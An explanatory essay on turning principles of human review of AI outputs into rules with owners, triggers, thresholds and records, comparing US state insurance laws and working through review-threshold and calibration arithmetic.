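# Turning AI safety principles into working rules: owners, thresholds, timeframes and consequences

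## Principles, rules and what separates them

Organisations that start to use artificial intelligence often adopt a principle such as "AI outputs shall be subject to human review", and few people would object to it. Suppose a city council adopts this principle and two departments apply it differently. In the housing department, a manager reads twenty AI-drafted letters for tone every Friday afternoon, after the post has gone. In the benefits department, a caseworker checks each draft against the claimant's file before sending it, corrects any figure that differs and records the correction. If the AI system gets a sum of money wrong in a letter from each department, the caseworker has a fair chance of stopping the letter. The housing manager may find the error on Friday, but only if the letter is among the twenty. Both departments have complied, so an auditor would have no grounds in the policy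 for faulting the housing department.

Almost every word of the sentence can be read in more than one way. "Outputs" could mean only the letters that reach the public, or every score and summary the system produces along the way. The "human" could be a specialist or a temp. "Review" could mean anything from a glance to a full recalculation, and "subject to", read loosely, means only that somebody could look if they wished.

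A sentence like this is a principle, a broad statement of an aim that leaves the reader to decide what it requires in a given case. A rule is an instruction specific enough that two people would usually agree whether someone followed it. The difference is one of degree: "Read every letter before it goes out" is closer to a rule than the council's sentence, though two people could still argue over what counts as reading. To make it more specific, somebody has to fill in the parts below.

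| Part of a rule | What it is | What the benefits department might write |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or condition that brings the rule into play | The system drafts a letter that states a sum of money |
| Threshold | The value or description at which the required action changes | Above £500, a second caseworker checks the letter too |
| Owner | The named person or post that must see that staff carry out the rule, and answers for it | The head of benefits payments |
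| Required act | What someone has to do | Compare every figure with the claimant's file |
| Timeframe | A time limit, minimum time or waiting period with a defined start | Within one working day of the draft |
| Consequence | What follows when a case crosses a threshold or someone breaks the rule | A letter without a completed check stays in the queue |
| Record | The trace that lets another person verify what happened | Reviewer's name, time of the check, changes made |

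The owner does not have to be the reviewer, who examines the output and can accept, change or reject it. Here the caseworker reviews the output, and the head of payments is accountable for whether the reviews happen, because a written control may not be carried out in practice.

### The early statements of AI ethics

Principles came first in this field. By 2019, at least 84 public-private initiatives had issued high-level principles or values for AI, according to *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019). These statements had apparently converged on roughly the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt thought the many people who took comfort from this resemblance were wrong to do so, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim and have a fiduciary duty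 to put the patient's interests first. They also have a long professional history with its own norms, proven methods for turning principles into decisions about patients, and legal and professional bodies that can hold them to account.

The lack of an equivalent to the patient matters most for how AI principles are worded. As *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020) summarises the argument, people in AI have no single party whose interests they all put first, so anyone drafting principles for the whole field has to accommodate very different institutions, and each accommodation makes the text more abstract. Agreement on the result can then hide political and moral disagreement. The argument rests on a comparison between two fields and does not show how much any of the 84 statements changed what people did. It also applies less to a single employer than to an industry, since a council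 can give its staff a common aim and discipline them. But when the council adopts its sentence about human review, it still lacks a method for applying that sentence to Tuesday's letters.

### What a rule costs and what it saves

Filling in seven parts takes work that isn't always worth doing. The usual economic reference is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which analyzes legal commands and uses "standard" to mean roughly what "principle" means here. Kaplow distinguishes the two by when someone gives the command its content. The author of a rule does this before people act, while a judge or other adjudicator does it for a standard afterwards, when deciding whether past conduct was good enough. Rules therefore tend to take more work to create, and standards tend to take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for adjudicators.

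A rule or principle is written once but applied in every case, so whether a rule takes less total effort than a principle depends largely on how often similar cases arise. If *W* is the extra effort of writing the rule and *s* is the effort it saves per case, the rule saves effort overall once the number of cases exceeds *W/s*.

In an invented example, the benefits department spends 2 hours of staff time adopting the one-sentence principle. Writing a proper rule takes 60 hours, because someone has to review past errors, consult the caseworkers and test a draft, so *W* is 58 hours, or 3,480 minutes. A caseworker takes 15 minutes to decide what sort of check each letter needs under the principle and 3 minutes under the rule, so the rule saves 12 minutes a letter and breaks even at 290 letters. If an auditor re-examines one letter in ten and the rule cuts her time on each from 30 minutes to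 10, the saving rises by 2 minutes per letter sent and the break-even point drops to 249. A department that sends 40 letters a week would reach that point in a little over six weeks, while one that sends five a month would need more than four years.

Rules also become outdated. If the supplier changes the AI system every six months and each change requires 30 hours of redrafting, the department must handle about 129 letters per half-year for the rules to save as much time as the redrafting takes. The busy department handles that many within a month. The small office handles only 30 in six months, so it would do better to keep the principle and let a sensible person apply it.

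Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out in advance what it requires. Few caseworkers with a full queue will spend 15 minutes working out what "review" requires. Most will guess, and their guesses will differ. So the figures above probably overstate the time a rule saves and leave out its larger benefit, which is that more letters get the check the council intended.

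Kaplow also separates when a command's content is set from how detailed it is. A rule can be simple ("check every letter") or detailed, with a dozen categories, and an adjudicator can likewise apply a standard in a simple or detailed way. People who complain that rules are blunt are often complaining about a simple rule, and a more detailed one might satisfy them, though it would take more work to write and apply.

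### Rules that catch too much or too little

Rules remain somewhat blunt however carefully they are drafted. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer built an account of rules around this fact and gives a short version in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). A rule is a generalisation that matches its underlying justification in most cases but not all. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive. It is over-inclusive because it keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, admits a bear. Even a rule that seems to fit its justification perfectly can misfire in circumstances that nobody imagined when drafting it.

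The benefits department's trigger has the same weakness. It is over-inclusive because a caseworker must check even a letter confirming that a claimant's payment stays at last year's figure. The letter states a sum of money, so it has to be checked against the file, although the system copied the figure from that file and is unlikely to get it wrong. The trigger is also under-inclusive. The council may use another AI system to rank claimants by suspected fraud, and no one has to review the ranking because it states no sum and goes into no letter, even though it may do more damage than any misprinted amount.

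AI regulators face this problem on a larger scale. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for risk. The threshold can therefore capture a weak, harmless model and miss a small, dangerous one. They see such a threshold as a first filter that requires developers above it to carry out an extensive risk assessment. Judgement based on that assessment then determines whether further duties apply.

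Schauer distinguishes rules from rules of thumb by how people treat cases that the rule fits badly. A decision-maker who does whatever the rule's justification recommends in such a case is treating the rule as a rule of thumb, which adds no reason of its own. A rule in the full sense is "entrenched", meaning that it gives people a reason to comply even when complying produces the wrong result. Schauer contrasts a police officer who may ticket only those driving above 55 miles per hour with one instructed to "ensure safe driving". The first has to measure a speed, while the second has to decide what safety requires on this road today. A middle course is to decide case by case but count the value of having a rule among the things to weigh.

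In Schauer's view, misfits do not make a rule defective. They raise the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it, as DeCew puts it in a review of Schauer's book on the subject. The practical issue is who decides. If each caseworker may skip the check whenever a letter looks fine, the council is back to relying on its principle, because the rule was meant to replace that judgement. A recorded, time-limited exception granted by a named person lets the council fix a misfit while the rule still binds the caseworker.

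Exceptions work better against over-inclusion than against under-inclusion. Schauer observes that admitting a guide dog despite a no-dogs rule seems a smaller assertion of authority than stretching the rule to exclude a bear, though he warns that this appearance can mislead. Office staff will also ask to be excused from a check they find pointless, but nobody asks to do a check that the rule omits, so the fraud ranking goes unreviewed until someone looks for gaps.

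### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues address lawmakers who have to decide how specific the duties on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, should be. They describe a spectrum that runs from a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to a specific requirement, such as testing each model for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Each requirement can sit at a different point on the spectrum and can move over time.

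Schuett and colleagues argue that rules give companies more certainty about what the law requires, and make compliance easier to verify and cheaper to enforce. But lawmakers have to know which behaviour is adequate before they can prescribe it, and they have to keep updating the rules as the technology changes. Companies may also tick boxes or exploit loopholes, and the paper cites Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as a stark example of such gaming. Lawmakers can draft principles before anyone knows what good practice looks like. Principles also stay useful for longer as the technology changes, and they leave companies, which usually have more expertise, free to devise better safety measures. However, they shift some of the responsibility onto companies and leave regulators room to be arbitrary.

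Specific rules suit risks that are well understood, where it is clear what behaviour would reduce them and where certainty matters a great deal. A wide gap between the company's interests and the public's is another reason to prescribe behaviour, or else to supervise closely. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues judged frontier AI unready for specific rules on most of these counts. Testing for dangerous capabilities, for instance, depends on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do through prompting, tools and further training. Methods were changing so quickly that a detailed legal protocol might soon have been obsolete. A council checking benefit letters, by contrast, knows the typical errors and sees hundreds of similar cases, and the people who would write the rule know the work. The argument for holding back on rules for frontier AI therefore hardly applies to the council.

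For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues propose that lawmakers begin mostly with principles, that regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and that regulators urgently build up their expertise. As good practice settles, the principles should be turned into rules. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It started with detailed requirements and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island and had come to look too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear technology came out of the military, so regulators at first knew more than industry did, whereas in AI the companies know more. This difference may explain why nuclear regulation developed in the other order.

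The proposal is also uncomfortable because a company that decides for itself what "safe and secure" requires is judging its own compliance. Schuett and colleagues assume that market pressure leads developers to underinvest in safety. They concede that this assumption could support either rules or principles, because companies might interpret a principle dishonestly but might also game a rule. They rely on supervision to address this. Developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before deploying it. Outside auditors would check whether companies had followed their own safety policies, and some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices.

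The objection loses much of its force if all of that is in place, but otherwise it seems right. Timing is the weak point, because lawmakers can pass a principle in one session, while a regulator may need years to hire people who can judge a safety case. Schuett and colleagues reply that judging a company's practices is much easier than specifying them. This is plausible, but they do little to show it, and they grant that regulators had limited expertise at the time of writing.

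Lawmakers can narrow the gap between principles and rules before the science of model testing matures. Schuett and colleagues accept that some duties are ready to become rules now, such as the categories of information that developers must report about their models. By the same reasoning, a law could already require a named executive to sign each safety case, and require the company to submit it to the regulator a fixed number of days before release and keep the test results. Such a law would specify the owner, the timeframe and the record even if the threshold for "safe enough" stayed vague for some years.

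## The questions a rule must answer: one principle in several state laws

A policy can name an owner, a deadline and a record, and staff may still never do the check. Auditors therefore ask separately whether an organisation designed a control well, whether it put the control in place and whether the control worked over the period under audit. A control is an arrangement meant to prevent or catch a particular failure. Loring and Baptista (2026), lawyers at the American firm Jones Walker, apply this distinction to AI in *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One*. They start from almost the same sentence about human review that the council adopted.

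They find that people use "control" for three things. The stated control is what a policy or contract requires. The operating control is the mechanism that carries out the requirement in daily work. For the benefits department, this might be a queue that holds each letter until a caseworker has opened the claimant's file, and enough caseworkers to keep the queue moving. The third is the evidence that the mechanism operated, such as a log of who checked which letter and what they changed.

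Any of the three can exist without the others. A conscientious caseworker who keeps no record of her checks looks the same to an auditor as a colleague who approves outputs without reading them, and a department can keep complete logs of a check that catches no errors. A draft manual from HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, already has assessors examine the policy, the procedure and the implementation separately. One of its example tests for human oversight is to open the AI application and confirm that an operator can evaluate its outputs and intervene. This test shows that the operator could intervene, but the assessor needs case records to find out whether anyone ever has.

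Checking one record is not enough either. Suppose caseworkers skip the check on 5% of letters. An auditor who pulls one letter at random has a 95% chance of finding a completed check. If she pulls 60, the chance that all of them have completed checks falls to about 5% (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). But if caseworkers skip the check only on letters demanding repayment, and one letter in 200 does so, a random sample of 60 will contain none of those letters about 74% of the time. She would have to sample them separately. Loring and Baptista describe this sort of gap when they warn that a control may fail in exactly the cases that matter.

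### Eight questions for a drafter

Loring and Baptista propose eight elements for turning a stated control into one that operates. The questions below condense those elements, and the failures are invented examples from the benefits department.

| Element | What the drafter must answer | How the check on benefit letters could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What event starts the review, and how will anyone notice it? | The supplier adds AI to an old form and nobody tells the department |
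| Actor | Which person or post does the review? | "The team" reviews, so each caseworker assumes a colleague did |
| Information | What must the reviewer have in front of them? | The screen shows the letter but not the claimant's file |
| Authority | Can the reviewer reject the output or stop the process, and do so safely? | Caseworkers may reject letters but have 300 to clear by five o'clock |
| Timing | Does the review come before or after the output takes effect? | The caseworker finds the error once the letter is in the post |
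| Evidence | What record shows that the review took place and what it covered? | The log holds a name and a click |
| Response | Who does what when the review finds a problem, or fails? | Errors go to a manager who cannot suspend the system |
| Feedback | What changes afterwards? | Caseworkers correct the same wrong rate by hand every month |

Authority is the easiest of these to grant on paper. A reviewer with several hundred items to clear by the end of the day can technically reject any of them, but Loring and Baptista regard that as a different control from review by someone with the time and support to disagree. They point to the EU's AI Act, which requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

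Approval in advance can prevent a harmful act, while monitoring afterwards can only detect it or limit the damage. Deciding when to review is harder with AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps. Someone who approves the goal at the start hasn't necessarily approved the tools the agent picks, the messages it sends or the records it alters.

The list overlaps heavily with the seven parts of a rule described earlier, but adds information, authority and feedback. It has no separate item for the threshold, and "actor" describes the person who does the work better than the owner who answers for it. Loring and Baptista draw on audit practice and offer no data showing that organisations make fewer mistakes when they ask these questions. They also accept that the formality should match the risk, since not every email that AI helped to write needs a full case record. The list is most useful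 for finding what a drafter has left out, and American health insurance law is a good test of it.

### How the states wrote the duty

American health insurers often decide whether to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. The patient's doctor requests prior authorization, and the insurer, or a firm it hires, judges whether the treatment is medically necessary. The industry calls this utilization review and calls a refusal an adverse determination. At least twelve states passed laws on AI in health insurance decisions between 2024 and mid-2026, going by WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*, a KFF Health News story, and two law-firm surveys, Mondaq (2026) and the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of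 the state legislation he had seen would require a human to sign off on the AI's proposals but didn't specify what signing off means.

Six of these laws show how far the wording varies. Three were in force by December 2026. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) took effect on 11 June, and the Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) on 1 July. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) also took effect on 1 July 2026, after a delay written into the law. The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) takes effect in two stages. Its limit on AI has applied since July, but its requirements for reviewers cover only requests made from 1 January 2027. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) and the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026), or Senate Bill 319, take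 effect on 1 January 2027.

Oklahoma and Pennsylvania had only bills. Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 went to the House Rules Committee in February 2026, according to LegiList's *HB 3675* (2026). Pennsylvania has two nearly identical bills, House Bill 1925 and Senate Bill 1113, and the House version was "laid on the table" as of 5 May. The National Law Review still listed the Oklahoma bill and Pennsylvania's House bill as pending in July.

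A "blank" entry means the provisions on review contain no answer. Another part of the state's insurance code, or a regulator's rules, may contain one.

| Text | Who must review | What they must read | Must their judgement be independent? | What goes on record | Who learns what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia SB 444 | A qualified review agent or entity; a clinical peer "participates" | Blank | Software may not "supersede" the peer's judgement | Blank | Blank | Blank |
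| Iowa HF 2635 | A physician in the same or a similar specialty; a clinical peer if the requester is not a physician | Blank for the first denial; medical records on appeal | Blank, but AI may not be the "sole basis" | Signed reasons; statement of the reviewer's qualifications | Requester gets both; patient and requester get the appeals process | Insurance-law remedies; loss of the authority to review for repeated breaches |
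| Utah SB 319 | Someone who knows the condition, or who consults a specialist who does | Blank | Yes, with an exception for those who consult a specialist | Blank for the single case; yearly totals | Patient and provider get detailed reasons; they and the regulator learn whether the insurer uses AI | Blank |
| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or health professional | The provider's recommendation, clinical history and individual circumstances | Blank, but AI may not be the "sole means" | Blank for the single case; yearly share of denials aided by AI | Patient and provider get the credentials of the clinician with oversight | Blank |
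| Indiana HEA 1271 (reduced payments only) | Any employee or contractor of the insurer | The patient's medical record | Blank, but automation may not be the "sole basis" | Blank | Provider gets the reasons; insurer must disclose AI use | Blank |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Blank | Yes | The responsible medical director's identity, for prior authorization | Provider gets written reasons, for prior authorization | Blank |
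| Oklahoma HB 3675 (bill) | A "qualified human professional" | None in Mondaq's summary | No | No explicit duty, but the regulator may audit | No duty to disclose AI use | None in Mondaq's summary |
| Pennsylvania HB 1925 and SB 1113 (bills) | A healthcare provider | Clinical records and other pertinent information | Yes | The reviewer's assessment; yearly compliance statement | Providers and members learn of AI use | SB 1113 only: a temporary stop on new enrolments |

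A state law can be strict about who reviews a request but lax about what the reviewer must read, or the reverse. Indiana lets any employee or contractor do the review but requires that person to look at the patient's medical record, so the reviewer could be a clerk who may not understand it. Iowa lets only a physician in the same or a similar specialty deny another physician's request, but it mentions medical records only for appeals. A cardiologist there could apparently sign a first denial after reading only the software's summary. Washington does best here because it requires a licensed clinician and lists what that clinician has to consider.

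Georgia's requirement is the least specific. A clinical peer, broadly a clinician from a comparable field, has to participate in the review. Participating could mean studying the whole file or, on a loose reading, joining a call for a minute.

Indiana's duty to review is also limited to claims that an insurer "downcodes", which means cutting the payment or paying for a cheaper service than the one billed. If an insurer uses AI to refuse prior authorization, the new chapter requires it to disclose that it used AI but does not require anyone to review the refusal.

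### Independence and the "sole basis" test

Iowa, Indiana and Washington all have some version of the rule that AI may not be the only basis for a decision. This requirement is too easy to meet, because a reviewer who glances at the AI's recommendation and agrees with it has arguably supplied a second basis.

An earlier version of the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444* used the same formula, providing that software could not be the "sole basis" of an adverse determination. The final text instead bars a system from issuing an adverse determination to a patient until the human review has taken place. Although this does nothing for the quality of the review, it seems an improvement, at least for an auditor, who can compare the time of the review with the time of the denial. Under the old wording, she would have had to work out what the decision had been based on.

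Arizona and Utah regulate how reviewers reach their decisions. In Arizona the medical director must review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of the signed law. Utah's wording is similar but has an odd exception. Reviewers who don't know the patient's condition may consult a specialist who does, and they then no longer have to exercise independent judgement, presumably so that they can defer to the specialist. But they still may not rely solely on somebody else's recommendation, and it is hard to see what else a reviewer without the relevant knowledge would rely on.

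Independent judgement is probably the most important of these duties and the hardest to verify. A doctor who agrees with the AI after an hour's thought issues the same denial as one who agrees without thinking. Schwarcz expects reviewers to drift towards agreeing without thinking, a habit that researchers call automation bias and have studied in experiments.

### Records, notices and penalties

A record of what the reviewer looked at would help to tell those two doctors apart, but none of the six review duties requires one. Iowa comes closest. It requires a signed statement of reasons that cites the criteria behind the denial, but the reviewer doesn't have to list the documents behind it. Arizona used to require medical directors to sign each written denial of prior authorization, until a separate law removed that requirement in September 2025. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health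 Insurance Denial Rules* reports that the state's regulator then explained that insurers must still keep internal records identifying the responsible director.

Several bills that had not become law went further. Pennsylvania's would require the reviewer to document an assessment of the patient's records. A second Oklahoma bill, Senate Bill 1967, would require clinical peers to document their review of individual records before issuing a denial, and would enforce this with fines and licence suspension, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Louisiana's Senate Bill 246 would have required a licensed physician to review all the medical records and sign the decision, but the state Senate withdrew it in May 2026. These bills are too few to show that documentation duties prevent bills from passing, and Oklahoma's House Bill 3675, which has no such duty, also stalled.

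The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, briefly covers the same subject in *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit. The guidance recommends that organisations log each reviewer's decision, including any override of the system and the considerations behind it, and test the process on a sample of decisions.

Notices to patients and doctors can partly make up for a thin record, because the people who receive them have a reason to complain. Patients in Utah will get a detailed explanation of a refusal and will learn whether their insurer uses AI in its reviews. In Iowa, the doctor who made the request gets the reasons and the reviewer's qualifications, while the insurer only has to tell the patient how to appeal. Washington requires insurers to give patients the credentials of the clinician who had "clinical oversight" of the decision, who need not be the person who read the file. Insurers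 there must also report each year the percentage of their denials that AI "aided". The reporting section doesn't define the word, so one company might count every case its software sorted and another only those where the software recommended refusal.

Of the six, only Iowa attaches consequences to the duty in the same act. Its insurance commissioner can use the remedies of existing insurance law and, after a pattern of breaches, suspend a firm's authority to conduct reviews. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) authorises the state's insurance department to investigate and discipline violators. Indiana's act lets the state fine a hospital up to $1,000 per violation for failing to tell patients about help with their bills, but its chapter on automated downcoding sets no fine. An earlier version of Arizona's bill would have classed a denial without individual review as unprofessional conduct,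 according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. The House's summary of the signed law contains no such provision.

Feedback gets the least attention. Washington requires insurers to review their AI's performance and outcomes periodically and to report which services they most often deny and then approve on appeal. A high rate of reversals would be good evidence that the first review isn't working, but the law doesn't require insurers to change their reviews in response.

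Legislators can defend leaving some of these questions unanswered. Schuett and colleagues proposed starting broad and adding detail later for frontier AI, and Indiana's law orders the insurance department to write rules for the new chapter. Georgia allows AI only within a review plan that already meets the state's standards. Insurers complain about the cost of complying with a patchwork of state and federal rules. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, a trade group for some non-profit insurers, told KFF Health News that time spent on compliance reduces the time available for getting patients the right care. These are fair reasons for keeping a statute short, but if the regulator has not yet written anything, they don't help a reviewer who has to decide on 1 January how much of a file to read.

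### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported on a review process at the insurer Cigna in which a doctor signed off on every denial. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

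Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said the process existed to speed up payment for routine tests. Its chief executive, David Cordani, told a congressional committee in January 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", and a spokesperson said the claims-denial process "is not powered by AI", WUSF reported. Cigna is being sued over its methods.

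At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. An insurer that reads "review" loosely saves a lot of money and can still truthfully say that a doctor approved every denial.

Cigna's point about AI shows why the trigger matters. If the software only matches codes, Iowa's limit on an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm or system" may not apply to it. Georgia's law also covers "other software tools", and Indiana's covers any automated process. In Arizona and Utah, it doesn't matter whether the software counts as AI, because the duties apply to a refusal on grounds of medical necessity whatever tool the insurer used. Iowa's separate rule on who may deny a request also applies regardless of the tool.

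The laws also differ in which decisions they cover. ProPublica described refusals to pay claims, but the review duties in Iowa, Utah and Washington concern prior authorization. Arizona's law covers both. As Schwarcz pointed out, no state law applies to the many employers that fund their own health plans, because only the federal government can regulate those.

Suppose, though, that an insurer handled prior authorization at the same speed, 1.2 seconds per case. Washington requires the reviewer to consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances, which nobody can do in that time. Rejecting cases in batches would be hard to reconcile with Arizona's requirement of an individual review. In Georgia the insurer could argue that a clinical peer had participated, and nothing in the new section would settle the matter.

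A regulator would first have to find out how fast the doctors were working. ProPublica got the figure from Cigna's internal documents. None of the six review duties requires an insurer to record how long a reviewer spends on a case or sets a minimum time.

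## Triggers and thresholds: when the rule applies

Caseworkers can follow a rule only if somebody notices that it applies. The benefits department's trigger is easy to notice, because a computer can search every draft letter for a pound sign. Other triggers depend on someone's judgement, and that person may prefer that the rule didn't apply.

Rules for reviewing AI outputs mostly use four kinds of trigger: the type of use, how much is at stake, a score such as the model's stated confidence, and a change in the system.

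| Trigger | What the benefits department might write | What makes it observable | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of use | The letter demands repayment | A label on each letter and a current list of AI tools | A manager who leaves a tool off the list or describes its use differently |
| Size of stake | The sum exceeds £500 | An amount on file before the letter goes out | A caseworker who splits one demand into two letters |
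| Score | The model's stated confidence is below 95% | A logged score, and past cases showing how often outputs with that score were wrong | A supplier whose update pushes the scores up, perhaps by accident |
| Change in the system | The supplier installs a new model | Version numbers, and a contract that obliges the supplier to give notice | A supplier that updates silently, or a manager who calls the update minor |

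A trigger based on the type of use works only if someone knows which AI tools the organisation has. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to a state audit covered by City & State (2026). A city spokesperson pointed out that the latest annual list of algorithmic tools was the longest yet, but its length doesn't indicate how many tools the agencies left out.

The size of the stake is easy to observe when it is a sum of money. The council's ranking of claimants by suspected fraud has no sum attached, so the department would need to describe the stake instead, for example as "any output that could stop or delay a payment". Using a score requires a record of how earlier cases with each score turned out. A hospital adopting a clinical risk score can usually look this up, but a department that buys an AI system may have to collect the record itself.

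If a rule for agents that work through many steps applies only when something in the system raises an alarm, it may miss many failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model read 95 failed runs from six systems of cooperating agents. In 72% of the runs, some message or observation had contradicted the mistake before the failure, but something flagged a problem in only 31%. The sample includes only failed runs, so it excludes any that an alarm rescued, and alarms may work better than these figures suggest.

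The drafter has to decide how much testing each change to the system requires. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for AI agents. If an organisation changes only its reliability target or its assumptions about reviewers, it can recalculate from existing records. If it changes its definition of a correct result, it can rescore old runs, provided the records are detailed enough. After a material change to the model, its tools or the kind of cases it handles, the organisation has to run the tests again. "Material" is open to interpretation, and a busy manager will tend to decide that a change wasn't material. Requiring new tests for any new version number would be cruder but much harder to argue with.

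### Working out a threshold

Someone has to choose the number for a numerical trigger. Round figures such as 95% are popular and easy to remember, but they aren't based on the harm an error would cause or the resources a review would require.

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong and *L* the loss if the organisation releases it. Let *d* be the chance that a review catches and fixes the error, and *c* the cost of the review. Releasing the output unchecked costs *p* × *L* on average. A review removes the share *d* of that loss, so it is worth doing when

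*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*L* × *d*).

Suppose an insurer uses AI to draft payment decisions. A wrong decision costs $2,000 to correct, reviewers fix 60% of the errors in the decisions they review, and each review costs $15. The threshold for review is 15 / (2,000 × 0.6), or 1.25%, so the insurer should review any decision more likely than that to be wrong.

The threshold falls as the cost of an error rises. If an error would cost $200, a review is justified only when the chance of error is above 12.5%. If it would cost $20,000, the threshold is 0.125%. A rule with one confidence cut-off for every case will therefore review too many small decisions or too few large ones. The insurer could avoid this by setting a cut-off for each of three or four bands of value, so that staff don't have to calculate a threshold for each case.

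If reviewers are in a hurry and fix only 20% of errors, *d* falls and the threshold rises to 3.75%. The formula then gives fewer reviews because the reviews are bad. The arithmetic is correct, but the insurer would probably do better to improve the reviews. The formula also assumes that there are enough reviewers for every case above the threshold.

Reviewers sometimes change outputs that were right. Let *w* be the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct output and *M* the loss when that happens. This can occur only when the output was correct, which has probability 1 − *p*, so a review is now worth doing when

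*p* × *L* × *d* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *M*.

Solving for *p* gives a threshold of (*c* + *wM*) / (*Ld* + *wM*). If the insurer's reviewers spoil 2% of correct decisions at a cost of $500 each, *wM* is $10 and the threshold rises from 1.25% to about 2.1%. If a spoiled decision costs as much as an original error, $2,000, it rises to 4.4%. Even if reviews were free (*c* = 0), with *M* at $500, checking decisions that have less than a 0.8% chance of error would do more harm than good.

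One objection is that some losses shouldn't be averaged with others. An *L* of $2,000 poorly represents a claimant who loses her home because of a wrong letter, even if most wrong letters cost much less. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with an optional second limit, such as a cap on the probability of a named severe event. A drafter can do something similar by requiring review of every repayment demand, whatever the formula gives.

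### When the confidence score is wrong

The insurer still needs a value for *p* in each case, and the most convenient source is the model's own confidence. If that confidence is well calibrated, about 99% of the decisions marked "99% confident" are right. The insurer could then apply its 1.25% threshold by reviewing every decision below 98.75% confidence.

Suppose the model is overconfident and 8% of the decisions marked 99% are wrong. In a batch of 1,000, the insurer expects 10 errors and skips the reviews, because they would cost $15,000 and save only $12,000. But there are actually 80 errors. Reviewers would have fixed 48 of them and saved $96,000, so skipping the reviews costs the insurer $81,000. Underconfidence costs less. If decisions marked 95% are right 99.5% of the time, the insurer spends $15,000 per 1,000 decisions to save $6,000.

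The errors in a confidence score may also differ between types of output. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on audits of patient records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system had to search the record, apply the clinical standard and answer yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", with a percentage for its confidence. Average confidence was 89% for both yes and no answers, but 86% of the yes answers were right, compared with only 66% of the no answers. When systems answered that a case was medically ambiguous, their average confidence was 80% and they were right 34% of the time.

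As Chatrath and colleagues point out, a threshold can still work with a badly calibrated score if wrong outputs tend to get lower scores than right ones. The organisation can measure the real error rate at each level of confidence and set the cut-off from that. The systems they tested showed this tendency only moderately. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same system, the right one had the higher confidence between 56% and 71% of the time, counting ties as half, while chance would give 50%. Some Gemini models also reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, and no cut-off can separate cases that share a score.

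The insurer should also regularly check a random sample of the decisions it would otherwise release, because staff who review only low-confidence outputs never learn how often the others are wrong. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1.25% of these decisions are wrong, it would need to find no errors in about 240 checks, which would cost $3,600. The checks have to be more thorough than ordinary reviews, since reviewers who miss 40% of errors will undercount them.

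### How much review a reliability target requires

Some organisations start from the share of results that must be right and ask how much human review it takes to get there. This is the approach in READY, which stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. If people review a share *e* of the cases, the overall success rate is

(1 − *e*) × (success rate of the unreviewed cases) + *e* × (success rate after review).

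Chatrath and colleagues split 750 audits in half. For each system, they used the first half to find the confidence cut-off that would reach the target with the least review, adding a safety margin of five percentage points. They then tested that cut-off, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its success rate reached the target (76% in the main comparison). The table shows seven of the 16 systems.

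| System | Right with no review | Share reviewed, if reviewed cases end up 90% right | Share reviewed, if they end up 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 68.8% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | 100% |
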